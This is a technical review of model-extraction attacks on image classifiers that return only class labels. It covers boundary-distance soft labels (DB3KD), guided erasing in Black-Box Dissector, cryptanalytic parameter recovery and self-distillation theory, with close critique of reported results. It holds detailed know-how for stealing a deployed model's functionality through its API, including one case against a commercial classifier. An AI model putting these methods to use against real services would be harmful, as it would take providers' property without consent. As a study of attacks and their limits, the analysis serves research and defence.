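An attacker who receives only class names can still measure how much an input must change before the victim model predicts a different class. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) uses this distance to estimate the probabilities that the API withholds. If a small change to the input switches the prediction from cat to dog, while only a large one switches it to truck, the estimated label gives dog a higher probability than truck. Wang developed the method, called decision-based black-box knowledge distillation (DB3KD), to compress models rather than steal them, but it works with the same limited access that an attacker has.

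A linear classifier shows why distance might stand in for probability. Suppose that each logit is a linear function of the input, $v_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, and that the victim assigns $x$ to class $m$. The distance from $x$ to its boundary with class $n$ is then

$$r_n = \frac{v_m - v_n}{\|w_m - w_n\|}$$

so the gap between the two logits is the distance times the steepness $\|w_m - w_n\|$. If the steepness were the same for every pair of classes, the distances would give all the logit gaps up to one common factor, which acts like an unknown temperature. In a neural network the steepness varies between images and between classes, and class names don't directly reveal it. As the one-input victims in the previous section showed, two models can share a boundary and still give different probabilities. So the attacker still has to guess how much probability a given distance is worth.

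### Three measures of distance

The measure in DB3KD that needs the fewest queries is the distance from the image to the nearest available image of the other class. It needs only the queries that establish the classes, but it doesn't account for where the victim's boundary lies between the two images. For the next measure, the attacker uses bisection to find where the victim's answer changes on the straight line from the image to one of the other class. The attacker repeats this for several images of that class and keeps the shortest distance to a change.

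A straight line from one image towards another rarely meets the boundary at the point closest to the first image. To measure the minimal boundary distance, which takes the most queries of all the measures, the attacker therefore starts from the point found by bisection and moves along the boundary until the distance stops shrinking. Choosing which way to move requires the local direction of the boundary, which Wang estimated from the victim's outputs for 200 slightly perturbed copies of the boundary point. The technique comes from research on adversarial examples.

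The three measures can differ a lot. Suppose images had only two pixels and the victim labels an image "dog" whenever its first pixel is at least 2. The photograph of a cat lies at (0, 0). If the nearest dog image lies at (3, 4), the nearest-sample distance is 5. The line towards it crosses the boundary at (2, 2.67), a distance of 3.33. The closest boundary point is (2, 0), so the minimal distance is 2.

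### From distances to a soft label

Wang set three requirements for the label. The class that the victim returned must score highest, a more distant class must score lower than a closer one, and an image that is far from all other classes must get a more concentrated label. To meet them, the formula adds up the inverse distances, $S = \sum_{n \neq m} 1/r_n$, and assigns the scores

$$a_m = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad a_n = \frac{1/r_n}{S^2} \quad \text{for } n \neq m$$

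which a softmax then turns into probabilities. Take a photograph that the victim calls a cat, at distance 2 from dog and 4 from truck. The inverse distances are 0.5 and 0.25, so $S = 0.75$ and $S^2 = 0.5625$. Cat scores 1/0.75 = 1.33, dog 0.5/0.5625 = 0.89 and truck 0.25/0.5625 = 0.44. The table also shows what happens when both distances double.

| Distances to dog and truck | Scores for cat, dog, truck | Probabilities at temperature 1 | Probabilities at temperature 0.3 |
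|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1.33, 0.89, 0.44 | 0.49, 0.31, 0.20 | 0.78, 0.18, 0.04 |
| 4 and 8 | 2.67, 1.78, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.003 |

Doubling the distances doubles every score, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. The label therefore depends on the units of distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance is 255 times as large and the label is almost hard. The temperature has to compensate for this. Wang chose 0.3 after a search in which values between 0.2 and 1 worked well.

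With three classes, the score gaps are proportional to the distances, as they would be for the linear classifier with equal steepness. Here the gaps are 0.44 for dog and 0.89 for truck, in the same ratio as the distances 2 and 4. With more classes, the gaps are no longer proportional. Distances of 2, 4 and 8 give gaps of 0.49, 0.82 and 0.98, so the formula understates the differences between distant classes. The label also becomes flatter as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, if the other nine are all at distance 2, the returned class gets a probability of only 0.18, even at temperature 0.3. The formula meets its three requirements, but its result is not guaranteed to be close to the victim's actual probabilities.

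Some evidence suggests that the distances reflect real similarities between classes. On average, MNIST images of a 4 lay close to the boundary with 9, and CIFAR-10 images of dogs lay closer to the boundary with cats than to the one with trucks. The victims' true probabilities showed similar patterns. But these are averages over whole classes, so they don't show whether the distances capture anything particular to a single image.

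### What the estimated labels added

The main experiments helped the smaller network a great deal by training it on the victim's own training images with their true labels. Its loss added a term for the true label to a term for the soft label. The table shows the accuracy with different soft labels. The two CIFAR-10 substitutes had a half and a quarter of the victim's filters. Flowers102 contains photographs of flowers in 102 classes.

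| Soft labels used alongside the true labels | CIFAR-10, half size | CIFAR-10, quarter size | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.28% | 72.21% | 92.18% |
| From random distances | 77.04% | 72.06% | 91.99% |
| From the nearest sample | 77.66% | 72.78% | 93.18% |
| From bisection | 77.92% | 72.94% | 93.30% |
| From the minimal boundary distance | 78.30% | 73.78% | 93.77% |
| The victim's true probabilities | 77.81% | 73.14% | 94.05% |

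The minimal boundary distance added about 1 point for the half-size network on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points for the other two. Labels from random distances did worse than no soft labels, both here and in the four other settings Wang tested, so the distances must contain useful information. The nearest-sample labels, which need no search for the boundary, gave more than a third of the gain in each column of the table.

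Random distances are a weak control, however, because they actively mislead the network about which classes are similar. A fairer one would be label smoothing, which treats all the losing classes alike. The closest thing to it is a comparison on CIFAR-100, where DB3KD reached 77.31% and a teacher-free method related to label smoothing reached 77.23% without querying any victim. A difference of 0.08 points is too small to justify the queries. (A larger victim did raise DB3KD to 78.65%, an improvement that a teacher-free method cannot get.)

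On CIFAR-10, the estimated labels also gave higher accuracy than the true probabilities, 78.30% against 77.81%. Wang suggests that the distance to the boundary may sometimes be more informative than the victim's probabilities. I would not conclude much from a difference of half a point, because the two networks trained under different conditions. The network with true probabilities trained for 200 epochs at a temperature of 20, and the one with estimated labels trained for 100 epochs at the temperature of 0.3 from the search. For the minimal boundary distance, Wang also tried several numbers of queries and reported the best test accuracy. The results come from five runs, but the paper doesn't report their spread.

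A thief has neither the training images nor their true labels, so the relevant baseline is a substitute trained on the victim's hard labels for unrelated images. Estimated probabilities might help more in that case, since the thief starts from poorer labels, but the experiments didn't include this baseline.

### Without the training data

A second, zero-shot version of the method, ZSDB3KD, uses no real images. It starts from random noise and repeatedly moves each image away from the victim's decision boundary, on the assumption that training images lie further from the boundary than noise does. It then labels the resulting images by their distances, as before. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 59.46% accuracy, compared with 79.30% for the victim. A substitute trained on unmodified noise reached 13.53%, barely better than guessing. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method reached 96.54% and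 72.31%.

Much of the CIFAR-10 result came from enlarging the transfer set with shifted, flipped and rotated copies of the synthetic images. Without these copies, accuracy was 37.58%. Wang didn't report a result for the same images with hard labels, so the contribution of the soft labels is unknown.

### How many queries it takes

Wang calls DB3KD query efficient because about 100 queries for bisection gave satisfactory results, and increasing the queries for the minimal distance from 1,000 to 20,000 raised accuracy only slightly. These numbers must be per image, because a single estimate of the boundary's direction takes 200 queries, so 1,000 queries allow only four or five estimates, too few to cover a whole dataset. Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022) interpret the method the same way in *IDEAL*, where they say it needs about 1,000 queries to compute the soft label of one MNIST image.

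CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The table shows how many queries an attacker would need to label all of them, and how many images the attacker could label with 30,000 queries.

| Queries per image | Total for 50,000 images | Images labelled with 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard label only) | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 5 million | 300 |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 30 |
| 20,000 | 1 billion | 1 |

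Even 100 queries per image may be too low an estimate. The bisection stopped at a tolerance of 0.00001, and narrowing an interval of length 1 to that width by repeated halving takes 17 queries. One search for each of the nine other classes would take 153 queries. The method as described searches towards up to 100 images per class, which would take up to 15,300. The number of queries also grows with the number of classes, since each class needs its own distance.

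An attacker with a limited number of queries gains more by labelling more images than by estimating probabilities this way. The best gain in the table of results above was 1.6 points, while labelling 4,000 images instead of 250 added 33 points in the CIFAR-10 attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The method is efficient only in the sense that its labels need 1,000 queries rather than 20,000. The number of queries it still needs explains the interest in probes that use fewer, such as erasing part of an image and querying the victim model again.

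Zhang and colleagues compared methods using equal numbers of queries. Their method, IDEAL, trains an image generator against the substitute without querying the victim, then requests one hard label per image from the victim. With 250,000 queries to CIFAR-10 victims of two architectures, IDEAL reached 66% and 69% accuracy, while ZSDB3KD reached 29% and 32%. With 10 million queries, ZSDB3KD reached 56.39%, still below the 63.77% that IDEAL reached with a fiftieth as many. The two methods also generate different images, so not all of the gap is due to the labels. But ZSDB3KD in its original form used up to 5,000 queries to label each of 80,000 synthetic images, or up to 400 million queries for the labels alone.

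### Training on the distance itself

Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, skipped the conversion into probabilities and trained the copy to predict the distance. They considered victims with two classes, written as $f(x) = +1$ or $-1$, and used the target

$$\ell_\alpha(x) = f(x)\,\xi(x)^\alpha$$

where $\xi(x)$ is the distance to the nearest input with the other label. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the hard label and $\alpha = 1$ the full signed distance. Two points on either side of the boundary, each 0.01 away from it, have the targets +1 and −1 in the first case and +0.01 and −0.01 in the second. The copy then no longer has to learn a sudden jump, and small irregularities in the boundary hardly affect its loss.

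Those irregularities often come from overfitting, so smoothing them away can make the copy more accurate than an exact imitation. At $\alpha = 1$, neural network copies made 7% to 17% fewer classification errors than copies trained on hard labels, but they disagreed with the victim 4% to 8% more often. This suits an attacker who wants an accurate model, but not one who wants to predict the victim's mistakes. With the best value of $\alpha$ in each case, classification errors fell by 12% to 20% and disagreements with the victim fell by 2% to 4%, but an attacker wouldn't know that value in advance.

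Jiménez and Pujol also reduced the number of queries needed to estimate distances by letting neighbouring points share them. Suppose that an attacker wants distances for 1,000 points and uses 200 probes in each round of search. Searching separately for each point, with five rounds, takes about a million queries. Grouping the points into 100 clusters of ten, with one set of 200 probes per cluster, takes 21,000. This is still 21 times as many as hard labels require, and the published curves count training points instead of queries, so they don't show which approach works better for the same number of queries. The data were two-dimensional synthetic sets and tables with at most 60 features, which are much simpler than images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the copies' predicted distances were already much less accurate with 30 or 60 features than with two.

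### What hard labels can reveal in principle

With enough freely chosen queries, an attacker can use class names to learn far more than distances to the decision boundary. Cryptographers have treated the model's parameters like a secret key. Their attacks target fully connected networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. The decision boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. These bends contain information about the parameters, even those of neurons deep inside the network.

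In 2025, Carlini and colleagues presented a hard-label attack. By their analysis, the work it requires grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and layers. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found a gap in this analysis. The attack needs inputs that switch each neuron on and off, but some neurons are almost always on. In trained networks with 20 layers, the chance of seeing the rarest switches fell exponentially with depth. Missing even one always-active neuron leaves an error in the next layer that more data cannot remove. Ito and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that recovers the combined effect of such neurons from the layer after them, giving a copy that is correct as long as those neurons stay on. They still described the attacks as entirely theoretical, because numerical errors build up from layer to layer.

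In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same researchers (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) later carried out a complete attack on small trained networks using only class names. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the copies gave the same class as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs. It took about 5.3 billion queries for each smaller network, or roughly 390,000 for each of its 13,546 parameters, and about 106 billion for each larger one.

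The test inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. High agreement on noise is impressive because Jagielski and colleagues found that ordinary copies do badly on it. But agreement on real images could be lower, since they may activate neurons that noise almost never does. None of the four networks contained an always-active neuron, so the experiment didn't test the case that causes the most trouble in deep networks.

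Even a perfect copy of this kind would show the attacker which classes the victim treats as similar for each input, but not the victim's confidence, because changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted class. The attack also requires high-precision arithmetic, knowledge of the architecture and the ability to send any numbers as input. An API that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels per colour, doesn't allow arbitrary inputs.

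## Erasing parts of an image and averaging predictions

Measuring the distance to a decision boundary takes many queries per image, but *Black-Box Dissector* tries to find the victim's runner-up class with a single extra query. The attacker covers the part of a photograph that seems to have determined the victim's prediction and sends the covered copy to the victim. If the prediction changes from "hummingbird" to "yellowthroat", the attacker has learned another class that the victim associates with the photograph.

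The attack's second component doesn't query the victim. It covers random parts of an unlabelled image several times, averages the substitute's predictions for the covered copies, and adds the image to the training data with the average as a soft pseudo-label. Both components erase rectangles, but only guided erasing gets new information from the victim, in the form of hard labels for the covered images it adds. Neither component changes the labels that the victim has already returned.

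### Covering the region behind the answer

In the earlier bird classifier example, the victim gave "hummingbird" only slightly more probability than "yellowthroat". The two probabilities came from different parts of the picture, one resembling a hummingbird and the other a yellowthroat. A substitute trained on the label "hummingbird" learns nothing about yellowthroats from the second part. If the attacker covers the first part, the victim should give "yellowthroat" the highest probability.

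Finding that region requires an attention map, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to a class score. The attacker can't compute the victim's map, because that takes access to the inside of the network, so they use the substitute's map instead. The method, Grad-CAM, works with feature maps, which are small grids of numbers inside an image classifier. Each grid has high values wherever the image contains some learned pattern. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ the number of positions in it and $g^c$ the substitute's score for class $c$, then

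$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial g^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad S^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average amount by which the class score rises when the values in the feature map rise. For example, if one map responds to curved beaks and has a weight of 2 for "hummingbird", and another responds to leaves and has a weight of −1, the attention map $S^c$ is high around the beak and zero over the leaves.

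The attacker draws a point at random, with a higher chance where the attention map is higher, and centres a rectangle of random size and shape on it. Random pixel values replace whatever was there. Since the substitute's map may be wrong, the attacker makes $N$ covered copies $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of each image and keeps the one on which the substitute gives the lowest probability to $v$, the class that the victim returned for the original:

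$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x_i}\ g(x_i)_v$$

This costs no queries. If the substitute gives "hummingbird" 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 on three copies, the attacker keeps the second.

The attacker doesn't have enough queries to send every image's best copy, so it ranks these copies by the substitute's confidence (the highest probability the substitute gives to any class) and sends the top ones. *Black-Box Dissector* describes these as the copies most likely to change the victim's answer, but that is doubtful because the ranking doesn't exclude the original class. For example, a copy of a hummingbird image to which the substitute still gives "hummingbird" 0.9 ranks above one on which "yellowthroat" has risen to 0.7, although the second looks far more likely to change the victim's answer.

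If the victim gives the covered image the same label, the paper takes this as a sign that the substitute's map highlighted the wrong region. Training on both the original and the covered copy with that label should shift the substitute's attention towards the regions that matter to the victim. But the label may also stay the same because the rectangle was too small, or because the victim can recognise the bird from several parts of the picture. In all these cases, the substitute learns that the visible pixels are enough for the label. In the paper's example images, the substitute's attention maps come to resemble the victim's during training, though this might happen in any substitute that becomes more accurate.

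Even when covering part of an image changes the victim model's answer, the new answer provides less information than a soft label would. It is a single class with no probability, and it applies to the covered image rather than the original. A patch of random pixels may itself push the victim towards a class that it ranked far below second on the original.

### Averaging over random erasures

For the pseudo-labels, the position of the rectangle is uniformly random. The attacker covers an unlabelled image $x$ in $N$ different ways and averages the substitute's predictions:

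$$y_p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)$$

Suppose the substitute gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 on three partly erased copies of an image and 0.35 on a fourth, in which the erased rectangle hides the head. The pseudo-label for cat is the average, 0.80. If the substitute instead relied on features across the whole animal, all four copies would score about 0.95, and the pseudo-label would too. Label smoothing would soften the label by the same amount in both cases.

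Training on the average prediction is a form of consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give the same prediction for an image and for slightly altered versions of it. A picture of a cat still shows a cat when part of it is covered, so a substitute model whose prediction depends on one small patch has probably learned something too narrow. Averaging makes that model's label for the whole image less certain.

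This assumption conflicts with the purpose of guided erasing, which is to find a rectangle that changes the prediction. The two can coexist because a randomly placed rectangle usually misses the most important region. When it hits that region, the average gives the other class a small probability, which is roughly what a soft label should contain.

The substitute then trains on everything together. Let $T$ be the original images that the attacker sent to the victim, $E$ the covered copies that they sent, and $P$ the images with pseudo-labels. With $\phi(f(x))$ for the victim's hard label and $H$ for the cross-entropy, as before, the combined loss is

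$$L = \sum_{x \in T \cup E} H\big(\phi(f(x)),\, g(x)\big) + \sum_{x \in P} H\big(y_p(x),\, g(x)\big)$$

There is no coefficient to balance the two sums, so the influence of the pseudo-labels depends on how many images are in $P$.

The attack repeats three steps until the query budget runs out. The attacker first queries a batch of new images and trains the substitute, then covers parts of images, queries selected copies and trains again, and finally adds pseudo-labels and trains a third time. The published algorithm counts as many queries for covered copies as for new images, which suggests that about half of the budget goes to covered copies.

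### Results with 30,000 queries

The victims and substitutes were all ResNet-34 networks, a common type of image classifier with 34 layers. The attacker had 1.2 million unlabeled ImageNet photographs, resized to suit each victim, and could send 30,000 queries. The four tasks were CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN), everyday objects in 256 categories (Caltech256) and the 200 bird species (CUBS200). The baselines were Knockoff Nets and four versions of ActiveThief with different rules for choosing images. The table gives test accuracy, with the best of the five baselines for each task. k-Center is the ActiveThief rule that picks the images least like those already in the transfer set.

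| Task | Victim | Best baseline | Dissector, random images | Dissector, k-Center images | Gain over best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.56% | 75.62% | 80.47% | 79.27% | 4.85 |
| SVHN | 96.45% | 89.85% | 91.57% | 90.68% | 1.72 |
| Caltech256 | 78.40% | 58.84% | 61.41% | 63.75% | 4.91 |
| CUBS200 | 77.10% | 34.64% | 36.28% | 44.43% | 9.79 |

The Dissector results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations below half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. Agreement with the victim rose along with accuracy, from 76.72% to 82.14% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.68% to 48.46% on CUBS200. All four substitutes were still less accurate than their victims, by 33 points on CUBS200.

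The abstract of *Black-Box Dissector* gives the largest improvement as 8.27 points, but the paper's final table shows 9.79. The smaller number comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which the attack reached 42.91% on CUBS200. The text also gives a gain of 3.88 points for Caltech256, where the final table shows 4.91. The final table has better results for these two tasks, but the text still has the old differences.

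Comparing attacks that choose images by the same rule better isolates what the two components added. When both used k-Center selection, Dissector beat ActiveThief by 5.03 points on CIFAR-10, 9.89 on SVHN, 4.91 on Caltech256 and 9.79 on CUBS200. The choice of images still mattered a great deal on CUBS200, a dataset of bird photos. With random images, Dissector beat the best baseline on that dataset by only 1.64 points, and k-Center selection added another 8.15. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, random images worked slightly better than k-Center selection, perhaps because a random sample already covers all ten classes.

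The attack also worked on a commercial model, a waste classifier sold through Amazon's AWS Marketplace. On 2,527 test images, the substitute was 12.63 and 7.32 percentage points more accurate than substitutes from two earlier attacks. Adversarial examples that fooled the CIFAR-10 substitutes also fooled the victim 5 to 16 points more often, depending on the substitute's architecture. Two defences that alter the victim's answers, at their strongest settings, reduced Dissector's accuracy much less than that of the three baselines tested.

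### What each component added

An ablation on CIFAR-10, again with 30,000 queries, removed or replaced the components one at a time. CutOut, a standard data augmentation, covers random patches of training images. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, which limits overfitting.

| Version of the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.47% |
| Full method, doubled weight decay | 81.65% |
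| Without guided erasing | 76.12% |
| Without guided erasing, with CutOut | 77.11% |
| Without self-distillation | 79.02% |
| Without self-distillation, doubled weight decay | 80.09% |
| Without self-distillation, with CutOut | 78.91% |
| Without self-distillation, with label smoothing (0.9) | 78.22% |
| Without self-distillation, with label smoothing (0.8) | 77.46% |

Guided erasing contributed 4.35 points and self-distillation 1.45, so most of the gain came from the component that queries the victim. Every version had the same budget of 30,000 queries. If the version without guided erasing spent all of them on new photographs, then querying copies of old photographs with parts erased was a better use of the budget. This is a stronger result than the distance-based labels in the previous section achieved, probably in large part because each copy needs only one query.

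It is less clear that the attention map is responsible for the gain. Replacing guided erasing with CutOut caused a 3.36-point drop, which the paper attributes to losing the map. But CutOut normally keeps the original label for the covered image and doesn't query the victim again. If it did so here, the two versions also differ in how the attacker picks the copies and whether the victim labels them, not only in where the rectangle falls. A better control would send randomly covered copies to the victim and train on its outputs.

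Label smoothing made the substitute worse than using no replacement, by 0.80 points at a setting of 0.9 and by 1.56 points at 0.8. *Black-Box Dissector* attributes this to smoothing giving all the losing classes equal probability, which hides the information guided erasing had obtained about which classes came second. This explanation fits the numbers and suggests that self-distillation does more than lower the substitute's confidence.

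The comparison with label smoothing isn't entirely fair, however, because self-distillation adds images from the unlabelled pool, while smoothing and CutOut only change how the substitute trains on images the victim has labelled. Some of the 1.45 points may therefore come from the extra images. Labelling those images with a single prediction, without erasing, would have shown how much the averaging contributes.

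The results with doubled weight decay are awkward for the attack. Rearranged, the four relevant numbers are:

| | Original weight decay | Doubled weight decay | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-distillation | 79.02% | 80.09% | 1.07 |
| With self-distillation | 80.47% | 81.65% | 1.18 |
| Gain from self-distillation | 1.45 | 1.56 | |

Doubling the weight decay recovers about three quarters of the accuracy that the attacker loses by dropping self-distillation. It also improves the full method by 1.18 points, so the main results came from a poorly tuned substitute model. The original weight decay matched the baselines' setting. The baselines might also have improved with a higher value, so the method's 4.85-point margin over the best of them could be smaller or larger than it appears. Self-distillation added as much accuracy with the doubled weight decay as with the original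 value. If it were only another way to limit overfitting, one would expect it to add less when weight decay was higher.

### Why a model can learn from its own predictions

A pseudo-label can help because it combines the victim's answers for many images into a label for one. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, worked out how this happens in a simplified setting. Some of the given labels are wrong, the network's features are fixed so that only the last layer trains, and images of the same class have more similar features than images of different classes. Under these assumptions, and with a linear approximation of the softmax, the prediction for training image $i$ after $t$ rounds is

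$$y_i^{(t)} = p^t\, e_i + (q^t - p^t)\,\bar{e} + \frac{1 - q^t}{K}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $e_i$ is the image's given label, $\bar{e}$ is the average of the labels given to all images of the same true class, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Round 1 is the ordinary model that trains on the given labels, and each later round trains on the predictions of the one before. The constants satisfy $0 < p < q < 1$, and $q$ exceeds $p$ by more when images of the same class resemble each other more closely. With every round, the image's own label counts for less relative to the group average, and the uniform part grows.

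Suppose 60% of the cats in a training set are labeled "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "truck", and $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.8$. The predictions for a cat mislabeled "dog" change as follows.

| Round | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.587 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.424 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.431 | 0.361 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.362 | 0.330 | 0.308 |

The first model repeats the wrong label. By the third round, the labels of the other cats outweigh it. By the tenth, the prediction is almost uniform, and in a real network small errors could easily change the order of the classes. In general, the correction succeeds when the true class leads every wrong class within the group by more than $1/((q/p)^t - 1)$. Here the lead over "dog" is 0.3, and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.33 to 0.14 over the first three rounds, so the correction first succeeds in the third.

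Jeong and Chung also tested a refinement that keeps only the first model's top two classes and gives each a probability of one half. After one round, the label of the cat marked "dog" becomes half dog and half cat. In their analysis, the true class then only has to be the most common label in its group, by any margin. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 42.74% with ordinary training, 45.25% after three rounds of self-distillation, and 47.46% with the top-two labels. With 70% wrong, the top-two labels did slightly worse than ordinary self-distillation, probably because they discard the difference in confidence between the two classes.

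The benefit depends on the labels having errors to correct. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, corrupted varying shares of the training labels, trained a model on them, and measured how much a second model gained by training only on the first model's predictions. Both models consisted of a new last layer on top of a fixed, pre-trained network. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

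| Labels corrupted at random | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

With clean labels, self-distillation slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets. With half the labels wrong, the best results came from giving the first model's predictions a weight above 1 and the original labels a negative weight, which raised the gain on Caltech-256 from 8.54 to 10.04 points. Das and Sanghavi proved, for a two-class problem, that self-distillation helps only when the share of wrong labels is between a lower and an upper limit. Below that range, the first model already predicts the correct labels, and above it, when nearly half the labels are wrong, the second model can't correct them either. Within the range, the second model classifies everything correctly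 while the first reproduces every wrong label.

In linear regression, weight decay with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each coefficient by $s = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the inputs vary in the corresponding direction. Self-distillation, which retrains the model on its own predictions, applies the same factor again, giving $s^2$. If $s$ is 0.9 in a strong direction and 0.5 in a weak one, the factors after self-distillation are 0.81 and 0.25. A higher penalty could also bring the weak direction down to 0.25, but it would reduce the strong one to 0.75. Self-distillation therefore suppresses the weak directions, where noise does the most damage, while shrinking the strong ones less. Das and Sanghavi proved that the best self-distillation can beat the best penalty when the true signal lies mostly in the strong directions. They also showed that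 in other cases it adds nothing to a well-chosen penalty.

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, derived a simple rule for when to use the predictions at a given penalty. The second model trains on a mixture of the given labels, with weight $1 - \xi$, and the first model's predictions, with weight $\xi$. If $R(\lambda)$ is the first model's test error, the best weight $\xi^*$ satisfies

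$$\mathrm{sign}(\xi^*) = -\,\mathrm{sign}\big(R'(\lambda)\big)$$

The predictions should get a positive weight if a stronger penalty would reduce the error, and a negative weight if the penalty is already too strong. Mixing in the predictions brings no improvement where the error curve is flat, as it is at the best penalty.

This helps explain the Dissector ablation. Doubling the weight decay improved the substitute, so the original penalty was too weak, which is when self-distillation should help under the rule. Self-distillation still added about 1.5 points after the doubling, perhaps because the substitute still had too little regularisation. The ablation included no higher weight decay that would test this. The gain may also come from the extra unlabelled images or the consistency under erasure, neither of which has a counterpart in linear regression on a fixed set of inputs.

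### When averaging keeps the errors

The theory of self-distillation mostly assumes that label errors are random, so that averaging over similar images can correct them. A victim's hard labels aren't random in this way. Suppose an attacker sends 100 similar photographs of small birds. If the victim's probabilities vary slightly between photographs, it might label 55 "hummingbird" and 45 "yellowthroat". A substitute that can't distinguish the photographs will predict about 0.55 and 0.45, which is a reasonable soft label. But if the victim gives every photograph probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it labels all 100 "hummingbird". The average is then 100% hummingbird, and self-distillation can't recover the second class. To recover it, the attacker needs a different query, such as a photograph with part of the bird covered.

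The victim's consistent mistakes survive averaging for the same reason. If the victim labels every fox as a dog, all the neighbours of a fox photograph have the same wrong label. The substitute's averaged predictions then repeat the mistake, which increases its agreement with the victim but reduces its accuracy.

The substitute's own mistakes are a greater danger, because they need not match the victim's. In the analysis by Jeong and Chung, averaging helps only if images of the same class have more similar features. A substitute that has learned to group birds by the foliage behind them averages the labels of different species that live in the same trees. Covering random parts of the picture doesn't help much, since most of the foliage stays visible. Suppose that the prediction for each covered copy has a shared error $b$ and an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared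 error of the average is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

so more copies reduce the part that depends on where the rectangle happened to fall and leave the shared part unchanged. The shared error is likely to be largest early in the attack, when the substitute has seen few of the victim's answers. In Dissector, the victim's hard labels remain in the loss throughout, which limits how far the substitute can drift towards its own predictions.

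Most of this theory concerns a second model that trains on the same inputs as the first, but Dissector's pseudo-labels are for new images. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) studied a second model that trains only on the first model's predictions for fresh inputs. This second model sometimes beat the first and sometimes did much worse, and more unlabelled data didn't always help. Combining the two models' predictions was safer. In linear regression with a weight penalty, the best combination beat the first model for almost every choice of penalties, even when the fresh inputs came from a different distribution.

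That combination is hard to find. Dang and colleagues proved that the first model's predictions on unlabelled inputs aren't enough to determine the best weight, but that a small set of correctly labelled examples is. A thief usually has no such examples. They could hold back some of the victim's hard labels, as ActiveThief does with a fifth of its budget, but this would tune the substitute for agreement with the victim and leave fewer labels for training.

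## Labels that are updated while the substitute trains

*Black-Box Dissector* gives soft pseudo-labels to new images but never changes the labels that the victim returned. Label refining in the narrow sense does change them. At regular intervals during training, typically once per epoch (one pass through the transfer set), the attacker replaces each label with a weighted average of its old value and the substitute's current prediction:

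$$q_{\text{new}} = \mu\, q_{\text{old}} + (1-\mu)\, p$$

Here $q$ is the label, $p$ is the substitute's probability vector for the same image, and $\mu$ is the momentum, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the label changes.

Suppose the label starts as "cat", the momentum is 0.9, and in every epoch the substitute gives cat a probability of 0.2, dog 0.7 and truck 0.1.

| Updates | Cat | Dog | Truck |
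|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.287 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.479 | 0.456 | 0.065 |
| 11 | 0.451 | 0.480 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 0.297 | 0.615 | 0.088 |

The favoured class changes from cat to dog at the eleventh update. After $n$ updates the original label still has the weight $\mu^n$, so if the substitute prefers dog to cat by a margin $d$, the change comes once

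$$\mu^n < \frac{d}{1+d}$$

With $d = 0.5$, the threshold is 1/3, and the substitute needs 11 updates to cross it, since $0.9^{10}$ is 0.349 and $0.9^{11}$ is 0.314. A completely certain substitute would need seven updates, and one with a margin of only 0.1 would need 23.

Steady predictions are a simplification, because the substitute is training on the label at the same time. While the label still favours cat, training pushes the prediction towards cat. Suppose that in each epoch the prediction moves a fraction $r$ of the way to the label, while the label moves a fraction $1-\mu$ of the way to the prediction. If they start at $p_0$ and $q_0$, they meet at

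$$\frac{r\,q_0 + (1-\mu)\,p_0}{r + (1-\mu)}$$

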